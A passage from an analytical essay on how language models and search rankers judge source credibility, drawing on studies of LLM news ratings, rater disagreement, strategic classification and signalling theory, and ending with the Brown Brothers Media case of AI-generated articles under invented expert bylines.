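Larger models more often declined to rate a site, especially an obscure one, and only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. Smaller models were more likely to rate a site they had misidentified. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Yang and Menczer also found that telling a model to identify as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings in favour of outlets on that side.

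In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (October 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models the text of the home pages of 2,286 news sites and asked them to rate each site reliable or unreliable, without defining either word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They agreed with it less often on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about a third of these unreliable.

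The researchers then gave two of the models only the sites' addresses, without the home pages. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it assigns a label and what share of the sites that deserve the label it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1 with the home page | F1 with the address only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.77 |

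The models could thus achieve most of their success without reading the site. They had apparently learned outlets' reputations during training and could recall them from the name. A home page normally shows the outlet's name too, so even the higher scores may depend a good deal on recall. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text also associate particular news brands with a level of credibility. It covers only eight outlets, and it treats a match with MBFC as agreement with one professional standard rather than as the truth about an outlet.

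Recalling a source's reputation can be a reasonable way to judge it, but this doesn't work for a site that opened last month. It also can't distinguish a specialist's article from one on the same site by somebody who copied the specialist's style.

### Rating unfamiliar sites from their articles

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, July 2026) addresses the problem of new sites. In an example from its appendix, Llama 3.3 rated gooddaytemple.com low because it could find no information about the site. MBFC also rates the site low, so the answer was right, but the same reason would apply to an honest new site. Google tells its raters not to mark a small site down for being little known.

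Another model, Gemma 3, described the same site as an established charity with a published address and board members, all of it false, and rated it medium. It rated a different low-credibility site high after inventing an owner with a doctorate in physics and a career in finance. Eldifrawi and colleagues give these cases as examples and did not measure how often each kind of error occurs.

Their own system never receives the site's name. It works from the site's articles and their dates:

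1. Llama 3.3 labels each article in four ways. It compares the article with material from a Google search and calls it factual, mixed or misleading. It also judges whether the article is politically biased, whether it uses propaganda techniques, and whether its title is honest.
2. The system weights each article by its age, so that recent work counts for more.
3. It adds up the weights to find, for example, what share of the site's weighted output is factual.
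4. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests on these shares, rates the site low, medium or high.

The weight of article i is

wᵢ = 1 / (y − yᵢ + 1)

where yᵢ is the year of the article and y is the year of the site's newest one. One site in the study, act.tv, had an article from 2025 and four from 2016. The new article has a weight of 1 and each old one a weight of 0.1, so after normalisation the new article accounts for 71% of the site's record. Llama wrongly labelled it factual, and this single error raised the site's rating from medium to high.

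The researchers used 300 sites, 100 at each of MBFC's three levels, with 25,141 articles in total. The system matched MBFC's rating for 88% of the sites, or 83% without the age weighting. As a baseline, GPT-5.5 was given each site's name and up to five articles, and matched MBFC for 59%. Random guessing would score 33%. In a separate test on 60 sites with articles newer than Llama 3.3, the system scored 92% and GPT-5.5, relying on what it had learned in training, scored 56%. Llama could not name the source of these articles when asked, so recall is unlikely to explain the result.

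The comparison somewhat favours the system, because its decision tree learned from MBFC's own ratings where MBFC draws the line between low, medium and high, while GPT-5.5 received no rated examples. The researchers also appear to have chosen the five features for the 60-site test by analysing data that included those sites. The system also needs enough articles from each site to rate it reliably. It rated Fox News high, where MBFC rates it low, based on a single neutral and accurate article, but it made no errors on sites with eight or more articles.

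Still, this is better evidence of a model judging what a source publishes than the experiments with names and home pages provide. The share of factual articles was by far the most important feature in the decision tree, and the page's design had no importance. But "factual" here means that an article agrees with what a Google search turned up, so a search engine that used the method would rely on its existing ranking to decide which sources to trust.

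### The nearest tests to E-E-A-T

No published experiment appears to have trained or tested a model on ratings made under Google's E-E-A-T guidelines. The closest is *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 100 queries and 3,996 sources cited by AI systems. It scores each source from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, several of which overlap with E-E-A-T. A page earns full marks for author accountability, for example, if it names an author whose biography and credentials a reader can verify. Other criteria cover factual accuracy, ownership and the reputation of the site.

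Two graduate students graded 45 pages by these criteria, and a language model graded the same pages. The model's grades differed from the students' by an average of 0.44 points on author accountability, 0.41 on the site's authority and 0.37 on factual accuracy. The researchers report larger errors for relevance (0.56), ownership (0.54) and freshness (0.91), although they also write that the error stayed within 0.5 for every criterion.

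Jin and colleagues also used the 45 pages to tune the model's prompts, so the pages are a poor test of how it grades new ones. They report no simple baseline, which matters because a program that always answers 4 for authority would also have a small error if most pages deserve a 4. The students were not specialists in the subjects of the pages, and the model graded from page text, so a well-made false biography could have received high grades from both.

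Some work uses the vocabulary of E-E-A-T for something much thinner. *On the effective transfer of knowledge from English to Hindi Wikipedia* (2024) applies a framework for Wikipedia articles whose three parts are expertise, authority and trust. It measures expertise as

0.255 × informativeness + 0.654 × readability + 0.557 × understandability

where informativeness is the length of the text. A long, clear article scores well on "expertise" even if its author misunderstood the subject.

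A model can also score trust as a step in predicting relevance. In one prompt from *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the model scores how well a page matches the likely intent of a search, then how trustworthy the page is, and then gives an overall score. The human labels in that experiment are for relevance, so matching them is only weak evidence that the trust score is any good.

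### Disagreement and shared mistakes

Suppose a model did learn to predict ratings very well. How much it had learned about expertise would depend on the ratings, which contain two kinds of error. Each one can be written as

r = q + b + e

where q is the quality the rater is supposed to judge, b is an error that raters have in common, and e is an error peculiar to the rater.

Raters' individual errors show up as disagreement between them. In *Are health websites credible enough for elderly self-education*, two specialists in health information judged whether 30 health sites were credible. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.733. Kappa is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If each specialist had called half the sites credible, a kappa of 0.733 would mean they agreed on 26 of the 30.

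Agreement also varies with the task. Eldifrawi and colleagues had three postgraduates judge 100 articles and correlated each pair's answers. The average correlation was 0.90 on whether a title was deceptive and 0.87 on misinformation, for which the students had reference material to compare with the article. It was only 0.75 on propaganda. Expertise is probably closer to propaganda, since a rater usually has no reference answer to check against.

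Disagreement between raters limits how well any model can predict their scores. If two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ and their individual errors are independent, even a model that predicted q + b exactly would have a correlation of only √ρ with one rater's scores, or 0.87 when ρ = 0.75. Engineers can raise this limit by averaging several raters' scores, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

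Averaging does not reduce b, however. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), annotators without expertise called about 95% of mainstream news outlets trustworthy, probably because the outlets were popular, while journalists judged 30% of them not credible. The two groups therefore disagreed on at least a quarter of the outlets. A program that labeled every mainstream outlet trustworthy would match the annotators' judgments about 95% of the time but the journalists' only 70% of the time. Hiring more annotators without expertise would make the labels more consistent but not more accurate.

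High agreement between a model and its raters cannot rule out a shared mistake, because shared mistakes also raise agreement. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to using language models to judge text. Researchers usually defend the practice by showing that the models' scores correlate with people's, which helps only if people's scores measure the right thing. The paper also cites evidence that models confuse one criterion with another, such as fluency with relevance. A model's "expertise" score may likewise partly measure good prose.

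### Evidence that is not on the page

Google has good reason to make its raters look outside a site. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2017), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 45 people evaluate live websites: 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. One task was to compare articles on bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both have sober names and professional websites.

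All ten fact checkers considered the academy more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the students did. The historians and students mostly read down the page, studying its layout, references, logo and web address. The fact checkers left the page almost at once, opened new tabs and looked up who was behind each organisation, a practice that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact checkers reached sounder conclusions in much less time.

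Appearance misled many of the historians, even though they evaluate sources for a living. The sample was small and the task was the fact checkers' usual work, so the exact proportions may not hold for other groups. But the result suggests that better-educated raters would not be enough to fix the labels if they judged each page without checking other sites.

A model that receives only the page gives the same score to any two pages with the same features, even if a specialist wrote one and an impostor wrote the other. Lateral reading by the rater can make the training label correct, but it does not add the writer's identity to the features. When pages with identical features have different labels, the model minimizes squared-error loss by giving them all the average label.

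Commercial search engines do have information from outside the page, above all links. *Correlation of Expert and Search Engine Rankings* (Nelson, Klein and Magudamudi, 2008) describes an earlier study by Amento and colleagues in which experts rated pages on five popular topics. Ranking those pages by number of incoming links put nearly four good pages in the top five on average. Nelson and colleagues instead tested whether search engines rank the websites of universities, companies and tennis players in the same order as expert lists rank the universities, companies and players themselves. Only 5 of their 57 comparisons showed a statistically significant correlation of at least moderate strength. Links in 2008 thus helped somewhat to identify good pages but were a poor guide to the standing of whoever was behind them.

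A language model with a search tool could in principle read laterally. In the preprint *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tools for reading web pages and searching the web, then asked them to assess 71 news sites. The Gemini agent searched the web for 23% of the sites and the GPT agent for 20%. For most sites, then, they worked from the site alone, as the historians and students did. The instructions partly explain this, since they presented search mainly as a fallback and forbade the agents to look for other people's ratings or opinions of the outlet, which are much of what a fact checker wants to find.

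### Shortcut features

Even when a page contains good evidence, a model may also go wrong by relying on another feature that predicts the label more easily. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Robert Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a common failing of neural networks. For example, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network could identify which hospital system an image came from almost perfectly, which helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common among patients at one hospital than another. It performed less well on images from a hospital that was not in its training data.

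The same thing can happen with expertise. Suppose engineers train a classifier on 1,000 health articles, half of them by doctors. Of the doctors' articles, 450 list references, but only 50 of the others do. The rule "references mean a doctor" is right for 900 articles, or 90%. The engineers then apply it to 1,000 answers on a medical forum, where doctors again wrote half. People rarely list references on a forum, so only 50 of the doctors' answers and 50 of the others have them. The rule is now right for 500 answers, no better than chance, even though nobody on the forum was trying to deceive the classifier.

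To expose the problem, engineers have to test on pages where the shortcut doesn't predict the real quality. Testing on more pages of the original kind would not have exposed it, because references predict authorship there just as well as in the training data.

News ratings may already contain such a shortcut. Loru and colleagues found that the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the centre or on the left. When the models listed the home-page words that had determined their ratings, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" came up often for sites they called unreliable. The researchers suggest that extreme rhetoric and misinformation occur together in the training data, so the models may rate legitimate conservative journalism as unreliable when it uses similar words. The lists are only indirect evidence, since a model's explanation may not match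 what produced its answer, but the pattern of errors does not depend on them.

People also use shortcuts when they judge sources. Loru and colleagues had human participants assess news sites by the same procedure as the models. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, the participants used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while the models relied on structural traces and on words associated with reputation or ideology. A Scientific American article about a test on news headlines describes human judgment more favorably, reporting that people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' justifications followed patterns of language. In both accounts, a model can reach the same verdict as a person in a different way. If the person also judged by style, a ranking model trained on that person's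 labels would learn to reward style even if it had no shortcuts of its own.

All these experiments used websites as the researchers found them. The sites' owners had no reason to design their pages for the people or models assessing them, except perhaps the owners of health sites that sought HONcode certification.

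## Why a learned trust signal attracts imitators

Site owners have a reason to design pages for a ranking model once it rewards something they can change. Search engines of the mid-1990s, such as AltaVista, relied largely on how well a page's words matched the query. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, allow that this may have been a reasonable guide to relevance at first. Then owners stuffed their pages with keywords and hidden text, and a close match became a poor guide to relevance.

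Whether a trust signal attracts imitators depends mostly on how much effort or money it takes to display, both for sources that have the quality it is meant to indicate and for sources that lack it.

### When a signal separates good sources from bad ones

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) analyzed job markets where an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see the applicant's education. He calls attributes that people can change at a cost "signals" and those they cannot change, such as age, "indices". Costs include time and mental strain as well as money. Spence found that employers can use a signal to tell good applicants from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less.

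In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* brings a gain of 1. The less productive applicants stay away if y* is more than 1. The others find it worthwhile if y*/2 is less than 1. Education therefore separates the two groups when

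1 < y* < 2

At y* = 0.8, everyone would get the education, so the employer would learn nothing from it. At y* = 1.5, only the productive applicants would get it, although in this example it teaches them nothing useful.

The same condition applies to a web page. A sign separates genuine sources from imitators when it costs the genuine source less than R, the value of a higher ranking, and the imitator more than R. But R depends on how much weight the ranking model gives the sign, so training that increases the weight also increases the reward for imitation. Suppose a thorough, well-referenced article costs a specialist $50 to produce and an outsider $300, and the extra traffic is worth $100. Only specialists produce such articles, so references predict expertise very well, and training raises the weight on them. If this makes the traffic worth $500, outsiders start producing them too.

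Unlike Spence's employer, who eventually finds out how productive each recruit is and revises his beliefs, a search company like Google may never find out whether a medical article was right. Its feedback comes from clicks and laypeople's ratings, so a mistaken belief about a signal can last much longer.

A signal also has to be easier to produce for people who have the quality it is meant to indicate. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Polished prose is easier for a good writer to produce, so it signals writing ability. It is weak evidence of medical knowledge unless good writers also tend to know more medicine.

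### A byline that anyone can add

A credentialed byline, such as an author's name followed by "MD", fails Spence's condition almost completely, because an impostor can type it as easily as a doctor can.

Experts write 20 of every 100 pages on some topic. At first, 90% of the experts' pages carry a credentialed byline, and so do 10% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a page with a byline is by an expert:

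P = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Here π is the share of pages by experts, a is the share of experts' pages with a byline, and b is the share of other pages with one. If the other authors notice that bylines help pages rank higher, b rises.

| Share of other pages with a byline | Experts' pages with a byline | Other pages with a byline | Probability that a byline means an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
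| 40% | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| 80% | 18 | 64 | 22% |

By the last row, a page with a byline is barely more likely to come from an expert than a page picked at random, which has a 20% chance. The experts' knowledge and pages have not changed. A ranking model trained when the probability for pages with bylines was 69% would keep giving bylines the same weight until someone retrained it.

A missing byline remains weak evidence against a page. Experts wrote 2 of the 74 pages without one (3%) at the start, and 2 of the 18 (11%) at the end. The model could keep using that evidence, but it would mainly penalise people who had not bothered to add a line of text, some of them experts.

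The calculation leaves out the risk of exposure. An impostor who types "MD" may lose more than a few seconds if somebody checks.

### Mimicry and the odds of getting caught

In "Trust in Signs", a chapter that Cook introduces and summarises in *Trust in Society*, Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta distinguish two problems of trust. The primary problem is whether to trust a person to do something. The secondary problem is whether to trust the signs that the person is trustworthy, since an opportunist can mimic them. Many of these signs are signs of identity. People take clan membership or a shared home town as evidence because they believe it goes with trustworthiness. A medical byline works the same way, by placing the author in a group that readers already trust.

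How much mimicry to expect depends on how often anyone checks, and how often it is worth checking depends on how much mimicry there is. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, models this as a game that resembles bluffing in poker. Some people have a valued property and always show the sign of it. Others decide whether to fake the sign, at a cost that varies from person to person. The target then decides whether to pay for an investigation. If d is the cost of investigating, l is the loss from accepting a mimic, and p is the chance that a mimic gets through an investigation, checking pays when the share of mimics among those who show the sign is above

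β* = d / (l(1 − p))

Suppose a search engine can check an author's credentials for $2, loses $20 whenever it promotes an impostor, and catches 80% of the impostors it checks. Checking is worthwhile if more than 12.5% of authors who claim credentials are impostors. If the share is lower, the engine stops checking and more impostors appear. If it is higher, the engine checks more often and some impostors give up. As long as the engine checks some authors and not others, the share settles at 12.5%.

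The formula does not include how much impostors gain, so in this middle range a larger gain leads to more checking but leaves the share of impostors unchanged. Cheaper fakes have the same effect. Fakes that are harder to detect raise the share. If the engine catches only 40% of the impostors it checks, their share doubles to 25%.

Outside the middle range, the gain matters again. When checking costs too much to be worthwhile, everyone whose cost is below the benefit becomes a mimic and goes undetected. In the last row of the byline example, 78% of the authors with credentials are not experts. The engine would leave them alone only if a check cost more than 78% of l(1 − p), the loss it avoids each time it investigates an impostor. That is plausible for most web pages, because there are billions of them, confirming a medical degree takes time, and most of the harm from bad advice falls on the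 reader rather than the search company.

Taxi drivers in dangerous cities have far more at stake in each decision. In *Streetwise*, Gambetta and Hamill (2005) studied how these drivers judge strangers who want a ride, and cite an official American estimate that a taxi driver is sixty times more likely to be murdered at work than the average worker. A driver who misreads a passenger bears the loss personally, so Fearon's l is very large and looking closely is nearly always worthwhile.

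Fearon assumes that investigators never mistake a genuine case for a mimic. Raters do make that mistake, for example when there is little information elsewhere about an honest small site, so his formula understates the downside of checking.

### Designing a rule that expects manipulation

A search engine can also try to choose a ranking rule that accounts for how imitators will respond. Computer scientists call the study of such rules strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books in their parents' home do better at school. A school could use the number of books to select students, but parents who heard about this could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

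They describe a game between a designer, whom they call Jury, and the person being judged, whom they call Contestant:

1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives each set of features x a value of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Contestant sees f and moves from x to the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of the change.
3. Jury scores a success if the classifier's answer for the new features matches the correct answer for the original ones.

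Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its features only if the change brings acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury moves first and can predict this.

Suppose the trustworthy sources on a topic are those that had at least 11 independent mentions on other sites before anyone knew the rule. Suppose also that being trusted is worth 2 to a source, and that it can buy further mentions for 0.5 each. A source will then buy up to three mentions to pass, at a cost of 1.5, but not four, which would cost as much as it gains. If the designer sets the bar at 11, sources with 8, 9 or 10 mentions buy their way in. If the bar is 14, a source with 11 buys three and passes, while a source with 10 would need four and stays out, so the classifier is again right about every source.

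But a trustworthy source that already had 11 mentions must now spend 1.5 on more mentions that add no information. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the cost that a classifier imposes on people who deserve acceptance, and criticizes earlier work for ignoring it and pursuing only accuracy. On the web, the burden would probably be heaviest for small and new sites, which have the fewest mentions.

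Raising the threshold worked because trustworthy sources started closer to it and so needed less effort to reach it, which is a form of Spence's condition. It would not work for bylines. A page either has one or does not, so there is no higher threshold to set, and adding one takes everyone the same effort.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient, near-optimal learning methods for what they call separable costs, where

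c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

That is, the cost of a change is the value of the final state minus the value of the starting state, like the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they proved that even finding an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it did better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, even when the spammers manipulated their features only a little and the assumed costs were considerably wrong. Changing some features would have hurt the spammers' business. A message that links to malware, for instance, is useless to its sender without the link.

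The model assumes that people know the classifier exactly. Google publishes its manual for raters but not the weights in its ranking models, so page authors have to guess how much each sign counts. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites evidence that people sometimes work to change a feature in the wrong direction. Such mistakes may be getting rarer, because site owners can now ask a language model, at almost no cost, how to divide their effort in response to a published rule. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) examines people who seek this kind of advice.

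### Gaming and real improvement

So far, every change an author makes has counted as manipulation. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that a rule can also lead people to do something worthwhile, as when an exam makes students study. They ask when an evaluator who sees only the results can get people to choose the useful kind of effort.

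In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units of effective effort to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 units to the test and none to the homework, while an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 units to the homework and none to the test. Each grade on its own therefore rewards dishonesty more than studying. But to match an hour of studying on both, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If the teacher balances the weights of the two grades, studying is the best use of the student's time.

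In general, write s for what an hour of study adds to each grade, and t and h for what an hour of cheating adds to the test and an hour of copying adds to the homework. The teacher can induce students to spend all their time studying if

s/t + s/h ≥ 1

If the sum is below 1, no rule can do it, however complicated, as long as better features never lower the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for any number of actions and features. They also found that whenever some such rule works, a weighted sum with suitable weights works too, which is the form the simplest ranking model takes.

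They apply the idea to a site that ranks restaurants by reviews and by the number of visitors. An owner can pay for fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both at once, so a ranking that balances the two gives the owner more reason to improve the food.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement in terms of cause and effect. If Y is the quality that matters, the improvement due to a classifier f is

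I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before]

A classifier encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the quality it is meant to predict, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For example, an employer may favour programmers with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute more to get hired become better programmers. But if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without getting any better. The data from past applicants may look the same in both cases.

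Adding a medical byline to an article does not give the writer expertise, even though expertise leads people to add one. Checking each claim against the research does make an article more accurate. A ranking model trained on rated pages learns only that bylines and checking both go with high ratings, and its weights do not show which of the two would improve a page.

However, rewarding a feature can encourage quality even if the feature doesn't cause it. Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which the classifier uses only an effect of quality, and people still improve because changing the cause and the effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone. Praise from specialists may be an example on the web. It doesn't make an article accurate, but rewarding it will raise accuracy if writing an accurate article is the easiest way to get it. If buying praise is easier, people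 will do that instead. The designer has to know both the causal structure and how much effort each change takes, and Miller and colleagues proved that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering that structure.

### What it costs to copy the signs of E-E-A-T

Some of the signs that Google's raters look for are much harder to imitate than others. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to copy.

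| Sign | Cost to an imitator without generative AI | Change with generated text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Byline, stated degree, "about us" text | A few minutes | Little for one page, a great deal for thousands |
| Author's portrait | A stolen or stock photograph, which a rater might trace | A new face with no original to find |
| Professional style and references | Hours of work or a hired writer | Close to nothing |
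| Written account of first-hand experience | Some research or a good imagination | Close to nothing |
| Independent reviews and links | Payment, or many false accounts | Cheaper text, but the accounts and sites are still needed |
| News coverage, recommendation by a professional society | Deceiving or corrupting an outside organisation | Probably little |

Experience and expertise are the most vulnerable to imitation because raters judge them largely from what an author writes. Authoritativeness depends more on other people's opinions, which usually take longer to acquire or fake. Raters use all of this evidence to judge trust.

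The middle of the table has changed most. Before language models, good style was somewhat useful as a trust signal because it took skill or money to produce. The content farms that Google fought around 2010 paid their writers little, and readers could often tell that the text was poor. A model can now write a fluent article and a plausible author biography for a tiny fraction of what a competent writer would charge. Specialists save time too, but good style now costs both specialists and imitators far less than a good search ranking is worth, so it no longer distinguishes them.

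Copying a photograph for a fake portrait was always easy, but a reverse image search could reveal that "Dr Smith" was a model from a stock library. A generated face removes that evidence. In Fearon's terms, it raises the mimic's chance of passing an investigation, which increases the share of mimics even when a search engine keeps checking.

Copying several signs together can also take less effort than copying them one by one. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) allows for this in its model, where changing one feature can make another easier or harder to change. An operator who has invented a doctor can generate the portrait, the biography and the anecdotes from the clinic with the same few prompts. A ranking model that counts these as separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. In the earlier example, a byline is at first nine times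 as common on experts' pages as on others. Suppose a portrait is equally strong evidence, and the model treats the two signs as independent. It would then estimate a 95% chance that a page with both is by an expert. If the same pages always carry both, the portrait adds no information and the correct figure is still 69%, the same as for the byline alone.

The table omits accuracy because it differs in kind from the other signs. A page is accurate if all its claims are correct, no matter who wrote it or why, so an outsider who copies accuracy by checking every claim has produced a good page. But it is easier for an imitator to write a page that a layperson cannot tell from an accurate one, and that page may get the same rating.

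### Whether publishing the criteria improves pages

Google can reply that publishing its guidelines helps honest authors. An author who reads that raters value originality, accuracy and clear authorship may write better articles, which would improve the web even if some people fake the signs.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model shows when this could happen. Suppose the ranking rewards how authoritative a page looks and how often other sites mention it. For a specialist, an hour of careful research raises both by 2. An hour of dressing up the page raises only its apparent authority, by 3, and an hour of planting mentions raises only the mentions, also by 3. As in the classroom example, which uses the same numbers, the specialist does best by researching when the weights are balanced.

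Someone with no training in the subject might get only 1 on each of the two measures from an hour of research, but can fake the same result in 40 minutes. The same published criteria and weights can thus lead the specialist to improve and the outsider to fake.

Generated text then changes the specialist's choice as well. If it triples what an hour of dressing up achieves, from 3 to 9, faking both effects of an hour's research takes 13 minutes on the page and 40 minutes on the mentions, a total of 53 minutes. In this example, faking is faster than research once an hour of dressing up achieves more than 6. No weighting of the two measures then gives even the specialist enough reason to spend all the available time on research, though professional pride or fear for their reputation may still lead them to do so.

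Some responses to the guidelines fit neither description. A real doctor who adds a missing byline does not become a better doctor, so the change would count as gaming under Miller and colleagues' definition, but it gives readers true and useful information. If every expert in the byline example had added one while the other pages stayed the same, the probability that a page with a byline was written by an expert would have risen from 69% to 71%. This benefit of publishing the criteria is real but small compared with the fall to 22% when outsiders respond too.

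Whether pages improve therefore depends on which criterion authors respond to. Following advice to check facts improves a page, but advice to make authorship clear mostly leads people with credentials to disclose them and some people without credentials to invent them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds that people may not know how a rule works or which of their actions cause improvement, so a well-meaning author may work hard on signs that make no difference to readers.

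These arguments are theoretical, and none of these papers measured how authors responded to Google's guidelines. A search company could not answer that question with its existing ratings. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) explains that learning the best rule for encouraging improvement requires labels collected after people have responded to it, but the designer has to choose the rule before those labels exist. The labels would also have to come from specialists, since lay raters might score a page higher because its author had added a byline and a portrait.

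## Fake experts and borrowed reputations on the open web

Journalists have caught publishers faking most of the signs of expertise that Google's raters look for. Some publishers invent authors, some buy a website for the reputation its previous owners built, and others pay for awards, coverage or citations.

### Brown Brothers Media

The best-documented recent case of invented authors is Brown Brothers Media, the company of the brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, which the technology news site Futurism investigated in September 2026. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company buys online publications known for covering one subject, such as space travel, parenting or business, and fills them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The operators of another network, with more than 200 AI-written sites, spent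 less than $2.25 on each article page, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026).

In 2025 Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million page views a month. According to the Futurism investigation, which Ziua News carried in Romanian as *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), the analytics firm Similarweb estimated the network's traffic at 64.7 million visits a month over the past year. That would make it one of the 30 most visited English-language media companies, well ahead of the American public broadcaster NPR and a little behind the Washington Post. The company had about a dozen staff. Most of the traffic came from Google, according to data from Ahrefs, another analytics firm. In a press release, the company had also credited search and Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles.

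The reporters found more than 50 invented writers on the company's sites. Many had impressive credentials, including two on Space Daily, a publication more than thirty years old. Tangermann (2026) examined Space Daily separately in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*.

| Author and site | What the site claimed | What the reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| "Dr. Katherine Chen", Space Daily | Fifteen years designing systems for deep space missions, formerly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | No trace of her outside the site |
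| "Dr. James Whitfield", Space Daily | Aerospace medicine researcher at the European Space Agency | The agency has no record of him |
| "Rachel Vaughn", Direct Message News | Dublin psychologist with a master's degree from Trinity College and membership of the British Psychological Society | The society has no such member, Trinity has no such course, and her portrait is a stock photograph |
| "Jordan Cooper", VegOut | Writer who hid tracking devices in his recycling to see where it went | A San Diego television station had run a nearly identical investigation in 2024 |

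NASA declined to comment on Chen because it does not verify past employment. Her absence from the record was still suspicious, because an engineer with fifteen years on deep space missions should appear in a few papers or conference programmes. Google also tells its raters to expect some record of people who publish professionally.

The company faked experience as well as expertise. One VegOut author, "Marlene Martin", was supposedly a retired English teacher who baked bread on Sundays and volunteered at a women's shelter. The company used characters like her to publish thousands of emotional personal essays, which nobody can check against a register of members.

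Exposing the fake experts required emailing a space agency or a professional body, or running a reverse image search. A rater could have done some of this, but only if they doubted an author on a site with a real history. Researching Space Daily's reputation would have turned up three decades of legitimate work by other people.

Brown Brothers Media deleted many articles and many of the writers after Futurism began asking questions. It conceded to Tangermann that before May 2026 its publications had used bylines that "did not identify real people" and some fake credentials. It said it had stopped using those bylines in May and begun removing or correcting the older articles.

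### Who found the sites first

The press exposed the network before Google visibly acted against it. During Futurism's investigation, VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily often took the top places in the "For You" tab of Google News, sometimes with several slight variations on one story. When Futurism approached Google before publishing, Google gave a generic comment and did not appear to take any lasting action (Harrison Dupré and Christian, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, 2026).

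The investigation came out on 17 September 2026. Afterwards, according to Mancini in *Google Warns Publishers That Fake Writers*, the sites showed signs of heavy suppression in Search and Google News, and by 30 September the company had stopped publishing. The timing suggests that Google responded to the article, but an automatic ranking change in the same fortnight would look the same from outside. Even if Google's systems had recognised the invented experts earlier, the sites had still reached the top of Google News.

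The systems may do better against other sites. Michael King, who runs a search marketing agency, told Digiday that many low-credibility news sites that had surged over the previous year were gone after Google's December 2025 core update, a broad change to its rankings. That is one consultant's impression, and the update was not aimed only at bad sources. Digiday's *Google's latest core update a reminder* found that 50 of 79 American news sites lost visibility, including Reuters and AP News, which each fell by at least 10%. Brown Brothers Media evidently kept or regained enough visibility to dominate parts of Google News in 2026.

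### Whether the false credentials raised the rankings

Traffic of this size shows that imitation can attract readers, but not which part of the operation attracted them. Brown Brothers Media had invented experts, established sites, a huge output and headlines written to provoke emotion, and any of these could have brought in readers. The Similarweb figures are averages over a year, so they don't show whether traffic changed after May, when the company says it dropped the false names.

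The names may have done little to improve ranking. In January 2024, Google's Search Liaison account said that bylines do not help pages rank better, according to Search Engine Journal. That statement is not conclusive, because Google has an interest in discouraging people from adding bylines to win traffic. A false biography may also help indirectly by persuading readers to stay or other sites to link, since clicks and links both feed into ranking.

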